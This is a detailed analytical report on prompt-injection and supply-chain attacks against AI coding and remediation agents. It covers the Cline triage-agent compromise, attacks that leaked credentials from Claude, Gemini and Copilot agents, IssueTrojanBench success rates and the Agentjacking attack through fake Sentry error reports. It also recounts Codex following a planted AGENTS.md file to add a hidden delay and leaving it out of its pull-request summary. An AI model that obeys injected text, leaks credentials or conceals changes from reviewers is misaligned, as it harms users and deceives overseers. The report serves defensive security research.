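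Bagmar and Saraf also built a fixed check that intercepts install commands and looks up names, sources and versions before anything runs. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they tried it on, missing only the error-message scenario because the recommended package exists on PyPI. It raised false alarms on 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages. The check contains no language model, so instructions in a README can't stop it from issuing a warning. However, they designed it around these same attacks, and it doesn't cover every way of installing a package.

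### Guidance files that name unclaimed packages

Setup instructions can become dangerous without anyone tampering with them. Many companies publish an llms.txt file, which describes their website or product for AI agents and often includes install steps. If the file names a package that nobody has registered, an attacker can register it, and agents that follow the steps may then install the attacker's package.

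Researchers from Pandex looked for such gaps in the summer of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, they checked 8,565 files and found 237 references to packages or domains that were missing, misspelled, moved or out of date. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* puts the number of files at 8,265, from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. It reports that 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to unregistered names. The 237 references and the 120 files may be counts of different things, but the file totals conflict, and one is probably a misprint.

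The researchers claimed some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when they ran. The first report came after four minutes, but that speed is weak evidence alone because automated scanners also install new packages, as one did in the Sophos case. The researchers also traced installations to AI tools inside corporate networks, which is stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware quotes them as saying that some of these networks belonged to "companies you have definitely heard of" in the Fortune 500, but it gives no names, so it's hard to judge how many companies were exposed.

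Someone had already used this technique with real malware. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) links that case to Clerk, which sells sign-in software, and describes a malicious npm package.

In these cases, the company wrote the file in good faith, the agent did what its user wanted, and the attacker supplied only the missing package, with no injected instructions. A filter for hostile wording would find nothing, and a signature on the file would be valid. Checking that the package exists wouldn't help once the attacker has registered it, but checking its age and publisher might.

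The same gap appears in other documents that agents read. Aikido's *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* describes an npm package name that more than 200 GitHub repositories mentioned but nobody had published. The researcher registered it before an attacker could. The title suggests that a language model invented the name, which then spread through skills, the instruction files that teach agents new tasks. When documents leave out a package name, agents can sometimes infer the correct one. In a control test by Bagmar and Saraf, all seven models did so from the project's code in every run.

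It's unclear how often agents read llms.txt files. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing-data company Ahrefs. In that study, 28% of domains published an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests, which makes the average file a poor target for attackers. However, webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) argues that the files are meant for agents that fetch one company's file while answering a question, which leaves less trace in server logs than a crawler does. An agent installing that company's software is likely to read the file.

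Some llms.txt files are not carefully written. A software update accidentally added one to Google's developer documentation in December 2025, according to webhosting.today. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that 2.54% of the files it collected came from parked domains, which have no real site and used the files to advertise themselves to agents. A small share also contained instructions addressed to the model reading them.

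### Dependencies that plant instructions

A package can also add to the instructions an agent follows. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers describe their project's conventions, and treat its contents as trusted guidance. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers used a malicious dependency to write an AGENTS.md file.

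The testers wrote a small Go program that used a library they had made for the test, and asked OpenAI's Codex to change the program's greeting. When Codex built the program, the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and created an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program. It also added a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary omitted the delay. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed both the delay and the comment, although they were visible in the code.

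NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that conclusion "a fair assessment", since the attacker's code was running before the agent read anything.

I̶t̶ is fair about how the attacker gets in, but it understates what an agent adds afterwards.

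Removing the library stops its own code from running, but a change that the agent wrote stays in the repository once someone merges it. If another remediation agent later moved the shop back to a safe version of the library, the delay would remain.

Planted instruction files have since appeared outside the laboratory. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer in October 2026. According to David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026), the file contained an instruction to install a known malicious npm package, and Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran. The company couldn't determine how the file had arrived, so the case isn't evidence that a dependency planted it. In the company's tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code.

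### Text aimed at AI scanners

Companies also use language models to decide whether a package is malicious, which gives attackers a reason to try verdict forging. In late 2025, Koi Security reported an npm package containing text addressed to AI malware scanners. The text suggests that its author expected models to read the package, but there is no known evidence that it changed any scanner's verdict. A scanner that also monitors what a package does when it runs could flag it based on that behavior.

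Agents that review code with tools can be led to run an attacker's code, which is a more serious risk than a wrong verdict. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof of concept in which text spread through a library's source code had this effect on Claude Code and Codex while they were assessing the library's security. A remediation agent therefore can't safely vet a new dependency in the environment where it keeps its token. Claude Code and Codex were general coding agents with permission to run commands, so the result doesn't show that the same text would fool a scanner that can only return a label.

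## Issue trackers: public reports that reached agents holding credentials

Issue trackers are the most exposed of the channels that remediation agents read, because anyone with a free GitHub account can file an issue in a project they choose and, in some projects, start its agent at once. The publisher of a malicious package, by contrast, has to wait for an agent to choose the package.

### Why strangers can start these agents

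When an outsider proposes a change from a fork, GitHub by default withholds the project's secrets from the workflows that run on it. But a workflow that starts on a new issue can run on the main branch with whatever tokens and keys the maintainers gave it, because opening an issue brings in no code. That was fairly safe when the workflow followed fixed rules, such as adding a label if the title contained a certain word. When a language model reads the issue, the text can influence anything the job can do.

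Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* (Aikido, December 2025) that the GitHub versions of Claude Code and Codex, like GitHub's own automations, ignore people without write access unless maintainers change a setting. Codex also gives up its administrator rights on the machine by default, and Daelman considers it vulnerable only if maintainers have changed both settings.

But strangers file many of the issues a triage agent sorts, so maintainers have a good reason to let strangers trigger it. In Aikido's tests of Claude Code with the protection off, an outsider who could start the workflow could almost always make it leak a privileged GitHub token. This was true even when the workflow kept the issue's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. Keeping outside text out of the prompt therefore does little to protect an agent whose job is to read that text.

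### How Cline's triage agent could reach a release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a triage agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude and started whenever someone opened an issue. They allowed any GitHub account to trigger it, and it could run shell commands, edit files and access the web. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

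The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem before the end of the month. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent with few formal permissions. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues, and the only other secret it could access was the API key for Claude. A different job held the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline.

The two jobs shared a build cache, which stores downloaded packages between runs so that jobs don't have to fetch them again. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if it wasn't set up to use caching. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but it can cause GitHub to delete old entries and then add its own in their place. Khan notes that a change GitHub made in November 2025 sped up the deletion, which made this tampering much easier.

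Another workflow built and published a preview version of Cline every night. It loaded packages from the cache and ran them in a job that held the publication tokens. So an outsider who controlled the triage agent could leave altered packages in the cache and wait for the nightly job to run them. The limits on the triage agent's GitHub token didn't prevent this, because writing to the cache didn't require that token.

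The nightly tokens were as powerful as the ones for full releases. Two marketplaces for editor extensions tie their tokens to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and full versions under the same publisher name. On npm, both versions of its command-line tool were the same package. Cline told Khan that full releases needed a maintainer's approval, which had "helped reduce exposure". But that approval only covered Cline's own release process, which someone with a stolen token could bypass by publishing directly to the registry.

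### Forty days to a fix, and a token that survived it

Khan reported the critical flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and emailed Cline's security address the same day. Further attempts on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February produced only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the triage workflow, which had read public issues automatically. Cline later told Khan that the delay of almost six weeks was "unacceptable".

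Cline also began to replace its publication tokens. According to its *Postmortem* (2026), it replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. Staff checked npm's page of tokens for the organisation, which showed none active, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

On 10 February Khan received an anonymous warning by email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for Cline on npm and the OpenVSX extension marketplace. Khan forwarded it to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. It had also audited all releases since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. The audit's result was right, but checking past releases couldn't show whether a stolen token still worked, while testing the old token would have.

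At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. It differed from the previous release only in an added install step that put OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Version 2.3.0 was the current version for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean one at 11:23. Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later.

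StepSecurity's monitoring had flagged the release after 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) gives two reasons besides the install step: a user account had published the release by hand, and it lacked the signed record of origin that came with earlier releases. Likhith writes that all earlier releases used trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release from a project's build workflow without a stored token. This seems to conflict with The Hacker News (2026), which reports that Cline added support for trusted publishing after the incident. In either case, npm still accepted stored tokens. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that maintainers should adopt trusted publishing and also disable publishing by token.

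### What Khan showed and what the intruder did

The evidence for the Cline case comes from different people and is stronger for some steps than for others, but news reports often describe the case as one continuous attack, from an issue title to the malicious release.

| Step | Khan's work | Evidence about the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| The triage agent obeys text in an issue title | Worked in every attempt on a copy of Cline's repository | An account filed an issue on 28 January with text copied from Khan's tests |
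| Altered packages reach the nightly job | Argued from Cline's configuration; Khan had used the technique on other projects | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February with signs of cache tampering |
| Publication tokens leak | Khan did not attempt this | An anonymous sender claimed to hold working tokens on 10 February |
| Someone publishes a release | Khan did not attempt this | Version 2.3.0 appeared on 17 February |

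Khan ran the tests with a personal Claude key and later stressed, in a note reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, that none of them touched Cline's own repository. The tests showed that Claude would run an outsider's code from the triage job. Khan only predicted what would follow from that, although later events fit the prediction well.

Most public information about the intruder comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Michael Bargury, a security researcher, used an investigation tool based on Claude Code to search a public archive of GitHub activity. The archive still held the 28 January issue, which its author had closed and renamed within about five minutes. The same account opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

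The issue appeared twelve days before Khan's public disclosure, so the intruder can't have got the idea from the disclosure. Khan had tested on a public copy of the repository, where anyone could read the test issues, and Bargury concludes that the intruder found the technique there. Researchers could avoid this by testing in private. But Cline had had Khan's report for almost four weeks when the issue appeared, and could have stopped the attack by turning off one workflow.

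Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter, not a criminal. The day before, the same account had tested a different weakness in a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for the purpose, and the Cline release installed a legitimate program instead of malware. This guess is reasonable, but it depends on the same person having filed the issue and published the package. Bargury's working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), list that as an open question because a third party might have obtained the tokens. Bargury also could not recover the script that the injected instruction led to.

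The failed nightly jobs are the best evidence for the middle of the chain. According to Khan, they had a distinctive fault that Khan's own published cache-tampering tool can cause. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. Prompt injection very likely led to the stolen token, since the copied issue, the failed jobs and the release came in the predicted order within three weeks. But no public record traces the token from Cline's nightly job to the person who used it.

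### Four thousand downloads

Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. Some headlines, such as Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, describe these downloads as compromised machines.

Download counts include repeat installations and downloads by automated builds and security scanners, like the scanner that installed Claude's test package in the Sophos case. Cline's tool had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report by the security company Socket listed in the AI Incident Database. That is about 4,300 in an average eight hours, so the figure of 4,000 looks like ordinary traffic. The figure is a rough upper limit on the number of affected machines, which could be far lower.

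The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team directly observed what it called a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that the install step worked on some machines.

The harm depended on whether OpenClaw started running. Likhith warns that OpenClaw sets up a background service that has broad access to the machine and would keep running after a restart. Plate rated the overall impact as low because this installation did not set up or start the service. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 29 January, but the Cline release fetched the latest version, so the flaw shouldn't have affected it. Cline said it found no evidence that the incident exposed user data.

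The harm was small mainly because of what the intruder chose to install. The intruder could have used the same token to publish a version that stole passwords, and it would have reached the same machines for the same eight hours.

A remediation agent might also have fixed only part of the problem. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's advisory, covers the unauthorised release, which an agent could fix by upgrading Cline to version 2.4.0. But that release had installed OpenClaw separately, so the upgrade would not remove it.

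### Attacks on Google's, Anthropic's and GitHub's agents

Cline's maintainers chose unusually loose settings, but researchers have also made agents from much larger companies leak credentials. Daelman's team at Aikido attacked a triage workflow in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Four months later, Aonan Guan and colleagues published attacks on three products under the name "Comment and Control". Guan's account is available as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

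| Target | Way in | What the agent could reach | Demonstrated effect | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's triage workflow for Gemini CLI (PromptPwnd) | Issue text | Gemini key, cloud token, GitHub token with write access to issues and pull requests | The agent wrote test credentials into the issue | Fix within four days |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key, GitHub token | The agent posted both in its review | One blocked command, new warnings in the documentation, $100 |
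| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini key | The agent published the key in a comment | Extra safety instructions in the prompt, $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | Hidden text in an issue that a user assigns to it | GitHub and Copilot tokens | The agent put four credentials into a pull request | First closed as a known issue, then $500 |

Aikido tested a private copy of the workflow with dummy credentials, so it never held a working Google token. The workflow allowed the agent only a short list of commands, mostly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. This was much stricter than Cline's setup but still wasn't enough, because an agent that can read a secret and edit a public page can publish the secret there.

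Google's workflow also stored the issue's title and body as separate variables, which kept them out of the commands the computer ran. This didn't stop the attack, because the model still had to read them.

Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same pattern in their workflows. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such problems, hasn't named them, and Daelman says only some of the workflows have confirmed attack paths. Some of the others can run only when a collaborator triggers them. The pattern was public knowledge, and Khan points out that Aikido had described exactly the mistake that Cline made.

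The attack on Anthropic's security reviewer has a narrower reach than the attacks through issues. GitHub withholds secrets from workflows on outsiders' pull requests unless maintainers change the default settings, so a project that kept the defaults would not have exposed its keys this way. Where a project had changed them, Guan found that the credentials also appeared in the workflow's log, which few people read. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

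That is awkward for a tool meant to inspect other people's code. It is defensible if users run the tool only on changes from people they trust, as Anthropic's documentation tells them to. But a user who sees "security review" in the name could easily assume the tool is suitable for changes from people they don't trust.

The attack on Copilot is closest to the work of a remediation agent, because the user gives Copilot an issue and expects a fix. It is also the only one of Guan's three attacks in which a person has to act before the agent starts. That check failed because GitHub's issue page hides comments written in a certain format, so the user saw a harmless request while Copilot also received the hidden instructions.

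Copilot also had the strongest technical defences. GitHub removed sensitive values from the agent's shell, scanned its changes for secrets before they left the machine, and limited which websites it could contact. Guan bypassed all three because the values were still present elsewhere on the same machine, the scanner detected secrets only in their usual form, and the allowed websites had to include GitHub itself. The agent then sent the credentials out in a pull request, which is how it normally delivers work. GitHub's rule that a person must approve workflows on Copilot's pull requests would not have helped, because the secrets were already in the branch by then.

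The fixes mostly left the agents with the same powers. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had added safety instructions to the prompt but had not removed any of the agent's tools. Anthropic had blocked one command instead of allowing only the few that a review needs. Guan expected a modified attack to work against Anthropic's tool but did not attempt a full one after the fix. Cline, by contrast, removed its triage workflow and stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publication tokens. These changes make builds slower and sacrifice some convenience, but they close the route whether or not the model resists injected instructions.

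### Why these flaws got no CVE

None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier for the flaws that Guan reported, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. The article says that this left people on older versions unaware of the risk. (It also describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan gives it as $1,337 and SecurityWeek reports the same amount.)

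The complaint matters especially for automated remediation because scanners and services like Dependabot can't flag a company's copy of an agent for an update if the agent's flaw has no advisory. A remediation agent could then keep fixing other packages while running a version of its own software with a known flaw that lets attackers steal its token.

The companies' replies to Guan suggest why they saw things differently. GitHub first said the Copilot problem was a known issue that posed no significant security risk, and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan responded with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to keep those credentials away from the agent. GitHub then reopened the report and paid, but called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". Anthropic similarly treated resistance to prompt injection as something it had never promised for its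 tool.

This is partly reasonable, because an advisory is most useful when it can name a version that fixes the problem, and no version of any of these agents is immune to prompt injection. If every vulnerable agent got a CVE record, the catalogue would fill up with entries that nobody could resolve. Cline's triage workflow is also a poor fit for a CVE record, because the mistake was in one project's settings and not in software that others had installed.

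But this argument doesn't cover every case. Anthropic changed its code to block the command Guan had used, so there was an older version with the weakness and a newer one with at least a partial fix. Advisories exist for this situation. Anthropic's own severity rating of 9.4 and its $100 payment make the lack of an advisory harder to justify.

Later flaws in this area did receive identifiers. Novee Security discussed CVE-2026-54316 and CVE-2026-12537 in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

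### How often coding agents obey a malicious issue

These demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often, because researchers tend to publish their successes. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) measured how often coding agents carry out harmful requests in issues. It turned six genuine issues from two open-source Python projects into 696 malicious variants and tested six combinations of agent and model on each variant, for a total of 4,176 runs.

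The agents carried out the harmful action in 2,776 runs (66.5%). Hyrax (2026), a blog post on the results, gives averages for each agent and for some of the models. The GPT-5.4 figures below are calculated from those averages.

| Agent | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Desktop | 84.8% | 73.6% | not tested |
| Cursor | 84.8% | 73.6% | 41.1% |
| Claude Code | not tested | not tested | 41.1% |

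The attack success rate depended on the model and hardly at all on the agent around it. A guide for Codex users, *IssueTrojanBench: 79% Attack Success Rate* (2026), reports that the model refused outright in 82.9% of the 1,400 blocked runs and distrusted the source of the request in the other 17.1%. The agents' own safeguards, including Codex Desktop's sandbox and approval settings, blocked none. Putting markers around outside text to identify it as data didn't prevent the harmful action in any combination of model and agent.

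In Bagmar and Saraf's study of setup instructions, by contrast, the same Claude model caught far more attacks in one agent than in another. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different agents, so they don't directly contradict each other. An agent's built-in guidance may help with some attacks and not others. Restricting an agent can still limit the damage, since an agent without access to secrets can't leak them. IssueTrojanBench doesn't measure that benefit because it counts whether an agent took a harmful action, not how much damage the action could have done.

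Success rates varied widely with the type of request. Agents installed a package of the attacker's choosing in 96.6% of runs, changed AGENTS.md or similar guidance files in 84.7%, and set up scripts that would run again later in 59.8%. Only 24.9% of attempts to overload the computer succeeded. Agents apparently complied more readily when the request looked like normal development work. Installing a package is a common part of fixing a bug, so an agent has little reason to treat the request as suspicious, and many developers wouldn't find it odd either.

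The changes to guidance files may be the most worrying result for remediation. Once someone merges such a change, later agents in the project will start work under rules a stranger wrote, even if the issues they receive are genuine.

Where the attacker put the request mattered much less. The success rate was 72.2% whether the request appeared in the issue, a comment, an attached PDF, a website or the source code. It fell to 16.7% only when the request was in an image's text description. Translating the request into French or moving it within the issue did not change the success rate.

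Such exact ties suggest that variants of the same request nearly always succeeded or failed together. If so, the 4,176 runs provide far less evidence than that many independent runs would, and the percentages could shift considerably with a different set of issues. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* notes that every run used the same instruction from the developer and cautions against using the results to rank vendors. Stronger models have come out since the tests. The ordering of the attack types is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

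The benchmark also assumes that someone has written a malicious issue and doesn't estimate how often that happens, which is the subject of Nakibly and Babo's census of text on GitHub. Every variant contains a request for a harmful action, so the results don't cover bug reports that mislead an agent using only false technical claims.

Even the lowest rate in the table would leave a public tracker poorly protected, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 41.1% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once about 93% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because attempts with the same wording are not independent. An attacker would have to change the request itself. But filing another issue is free, and the intruder at Cline filed several.

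## Error reports and output from scanned systems

Filing an issue on GitHub requires an account and leaves a public record, which let Bargury reconstruct much of the attack on Cline. An outsider can send a false error report without an account, and usually only the company that receives it sees it.

### Why anyone can send an error report

When a web shop's page crashes in a visitor's browser, the shop's servers may not detect it. Monitoring services such as Sentry provide a small program that the shop includes in its pages. If something goes wrong, the program sends Sentry the error message, the stack trace and some details of what the visitor was doing. It also sends a key, called a DSN, that identifies the project the report belongs to.

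The browser needs this key to send a report, so anyone can find it in the page's code. The key lets people add reports but not read them, and Sentry describes it as safe to publish. Cloudflare and Datadog also use public write keys, according to TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Barak Sternberg of the security company Tenet.

This design was reasonable when only people read the reports. Someone who misused the key could fill a project with junk reports, but Sentry lets customers limit the number it accepts. A developer who opened a strange report would look for the bug in the code. If the report recommended an unfamiliar program, the developer would still have to decide to run it.

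Developers now connect coding agents to Sentry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools. When a developer asks the agent to fix unresolved errors, the connector fetches the reports and returns them as text. The agent often also has a shell, where it can run commands with the developer's permissions. Strangers who have a key for adding error reports can therefore put text in front of such an agent.

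### The Agentjacking study

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes Agentjacking, Tenet's name for an attack on this arrangement. Tenet sent false errors that imitated the layout of Sentry's own advice and recommended a diagnostic package, which Tenet had published to test whether agents would run it. When a developer asked an agent for help with unresolved errors, the agent ran the package, which checked what credentials it could reach and reported back to Tenet.

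The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex with a success rate of 85%, but it's unclear what this is a percentage of. *Agentjacking* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, describes it as the share of successful attempts in tests of more than 100 agent instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives the rate alongside "over 100 real-world targets". But Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the package. About 85 attempts succeeded if 100 is the number of tests, but if it is the number of successes, Tenet must have made around 120 attempts.

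The accounts also differ on whether the organisations had agreed to take part. Pinggy, a software company, calls them "consenting". Tenet's report mentions "controlled testing" but also says the research shows how easily agents can be hijacked "in the wild". Consent affects what the result means because volunteers may have set up an agent especially for the test, whereas a company that knew nothing about it would have been using its normal settings. The count of 100 also depends on how well Tenet told agents apart from automated scanners.

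Even on the most favourable reading, a company that receives a false error has less than an 85% chance of being hijacked. Someone there first has to use an agent that is connected to Sentry and can run commands, and the agent has to open that particular report.

Tenet also counted 2,388 "exposed" organisations, 71 of them with websites among the million most popular. It called an organisation exposed if it found a working key that could be used to submit a false report. Any company that uses Sentry in its web pages as intended could meet that definition, even if it has never used a coding agent, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies an attacker could harm.

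Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, concludes in its report that the only place left to stop the attack is inside the running agent. It argues that firewalls and similar tools miss the attack because the developer has authorised every action. That is a fair criticism of tools that look only for unauthorised access, but the report's title goes further, claiming that "nothing catches it". If Pinggy is right that most of the failed attempts involved agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar package, an ordinary approval prompt did catch the attack in those cases.

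### Sentry's reply

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026, and Sentry acknowledged it the same day. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible", and instead added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's test. Slightly different wording would get past the filter.

Vaughan (2026) writes in *Agentjacking* that Sentry was referring to the point of ingestion, where reports enter its system, and that it left the root cause to model vendors and agent developers. Accounts differ on what the reply said about middleware, which is software between the model and its tools. Hyrax (2026) reports Sentry as noting that model vendors already run middleware against such attacks. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports Sentry as advising that middleware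 is the only defence. All of this comes from Tenet, since Sentry had made no statement of its own by mid-June, according to the yage.ai post.

As Sentry says, it can't verify who sent a report. Its documentation describes a setting that rejects reports from unfamiliar websites, based on a header that names the site. But many genuine reports come from servers and have no such header, so Sentry always accepts reports without one. A stricter key wouldn't solve this either, because a visitor can copy any key the browser uses.

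Sentry also can't simply block reports that contain commands. Real error messages often include code, and some tell the developer to install a missing package. A filter strict enough to stop every imitation would remove information that developers need.

However, a system can make a report safer without knowing who sent it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with agents that run computer infrastructure and read its telemetry, the logs and measurements a system records about itself. Outsiders sent requests that planted misleading telemetry, which led the agents to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance.

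This is good evidence against giving up on filtering, but it may not fully apply to Sentry. In a server log, the operator's software usually writes most of an entry, and the visitor supplies only a few values that a filter can remove or replace. But someone with a Sentry key can invent the whole report, including the stack trace. A filter could check whether the functions in the trace exist in the shop's code, but much of a web page's code is public, so an attacker could copy real function names from it.

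### Would marking outsiders' text help?

The connector is a better place for a defence than the point of ingestion. Sentry makes the connector, which can separate the report's fields from those Sentry added, such as the number of times an error has occurred. It could label the report's fields as outside text and strip out formatting that imitates Sentry's advice.

The risk was foreseeable. On 26 March, ten weeks before Tenet contacted Sentry, an audit by the security company Snyk of a skill that teaches agents to read Sentry data flagged error messages and stack traces as untrusted content that could influence the agent (skills.sh, 2026). Glama's *Security*, a copy of the connector's documentation, lists four protections against prompt injection. They check the agent's requests to the connector and prevent the connector from running commands itself. None covers the text that the connector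 returns, and in Tenet's attack the agent ran the command in its own shell.

Removing the imitation would make false reports less convincing and take developers little effort, but labels alone probably wouldn't protect the agent. Tenet instructed agents to treat tool output as untrusted, and the agents still ran the package. According to Sternberg, the agent treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply a warning about outside data. This is plausible, but it's a guess about what happens inside the model.

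Tenet's test used a general warning. A label on the exact field would give the model more specific information, but markers around outside text failed in IssueTrojanBench.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that defences of this kind fail against a persistent attacker. Its attacking program revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked the model's output. The attacks tried to make a model reveal secrets, which are easier to check for than a bad package, so that code may not work as well in remediation.

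Labels could still be useful to the software around the model. If the connector marks an error message as outside text, the agent's harness could require approval for any new package the agent tries to install after reading it. That rule would work even if the label had no effect on the model. But fixing a bug often requires a new package, and developers who get many approval requests may start approving them without looking.

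Each company in this chain has a reason to leave the problem to another. Sentry pointed to the makers of models and agents as responsible. Willison recounts an earlier case in which the security company Zenity told Cursor about an injection through a connector. Cursor replied that users should enable only connectors that access trusted content. A customer who followed that advice could not connect Cursor to Sentry.

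Sternberg compares this to the early days of cloud computing, before vendors and customers had agreed on who was responsible for what. Sternberg argues that Sentry can't see what an agent does with a report, while Anthropic doesn't know enough about a customer's business to judge every package. That is true, but Sentry could still label its fields, and agent makers could have their agents ask before running unfamiliar code. Tenet has released a free configuration, Agent-JackStop, that hardens Claude Code and Cursor against such attacks.

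### Replies from systems under test

A remediation agent may also send requests to a running server and read the replies, to reproduce a flaw or check a repair. Whoever controls the server controls those replies, and that could be an attacker who has already broken into it.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested this attack on CAI, an open-source framework for agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities. They had an agent examine a web server whose pages contained injected instructions disguised as evidence of a flaw. The agent treated the text as a discovery and started to investigate it. A security agent may be especially easy to fool this way because it is looking for suspicious text.

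Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning wrote 14 versions of the attack and tried each ten times. The attack succeeded in 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) and took about 20 seconds on average. Success rates ranged from 70% to 100% depending on how they disguised the instructions. The attacks succeeded even though CAI had labelled the server's replies as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label made the text seem more trustworthy, but they didn't compare runs with and without it.

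Later defences let CAI run its commands in an isolated container and added filters that search replies for signs of injection, block certain scripts and check the agent's commands before they run. With these defences on, none of 140 attempts succeeded, and the average delay was 12 milliseconds.

That result is limited evidence of protection, because Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning built the defences around the same 14 attacks they tested. All 14 had got past CAI's earlier guardrails, so new attacks might get past these. Even if the 140 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile. They also report a false-alarm rate below 0.1% without explaining how they measured it, and they generalise to all AI security agents from tests of one framework.

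The agents that criminals use to break into networks have the same weakness, and defenders have begun to exploit it. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) placed instructions in the greeting that a service sends to anyone who scans it, to disrupt an attacking agent early. By July 2026, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) had described such disruption as a distinct line of research.

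If a company plants instructions in its services to stop intruders' agents, its own remediation agent may read them when it scans those services. An instruction meant to make an intruder's agent stop could also make the company's agent skip a server that needs a repair. The company could avoid this by keeping a list of the planted instructions and using ordinary code to remove them from scan results before the model reads the results.

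## False claims and misleading bug reports: harm without an injected instruction

A company can remove planted instructions from its scan results if it knows their wording. False statements are harder to remove because they look like true ones. Suppose the web shop's agent reads a report that falsely says the file-upload flaw can't be exploited on servers with a certain setting. If the agent treats this as true, it will give the flaw a low priority. The report contains no instruction to do so, and lowering the priority of harmless flaws is part of the agent's normal work.

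Berger warned of the opposite error with the fabricated SQLite records: a patch for a flaw that doesn't exist.

Claims and instructions are hard to separate in bug reports, because the reports usually ask for a change. A maintainer who assigns an issue to an agent wants the agent to do what the issue asks, so a stranger's request to undo last month's change to the login code falls within the agent's task. The harm comes from the false reason given for the request, such as a claim that the change broke the site. Some of the reports that researchers have tested also ask for things no bug fix would need, which makes them more like ordinary injected instructions.

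### Write-ups with a false claim

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested how security agents respond to false technical claims. Their agent used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. The library held 8,651 security write-ups, which are public accounts of how someone found or exploited a flaw. The researchers added their own write-ups, which took 30 to 60 minutes each to write, to a private copy of the library. Each contained a false claim, typically about how an outside component behaves, but no direct instructions to the model.

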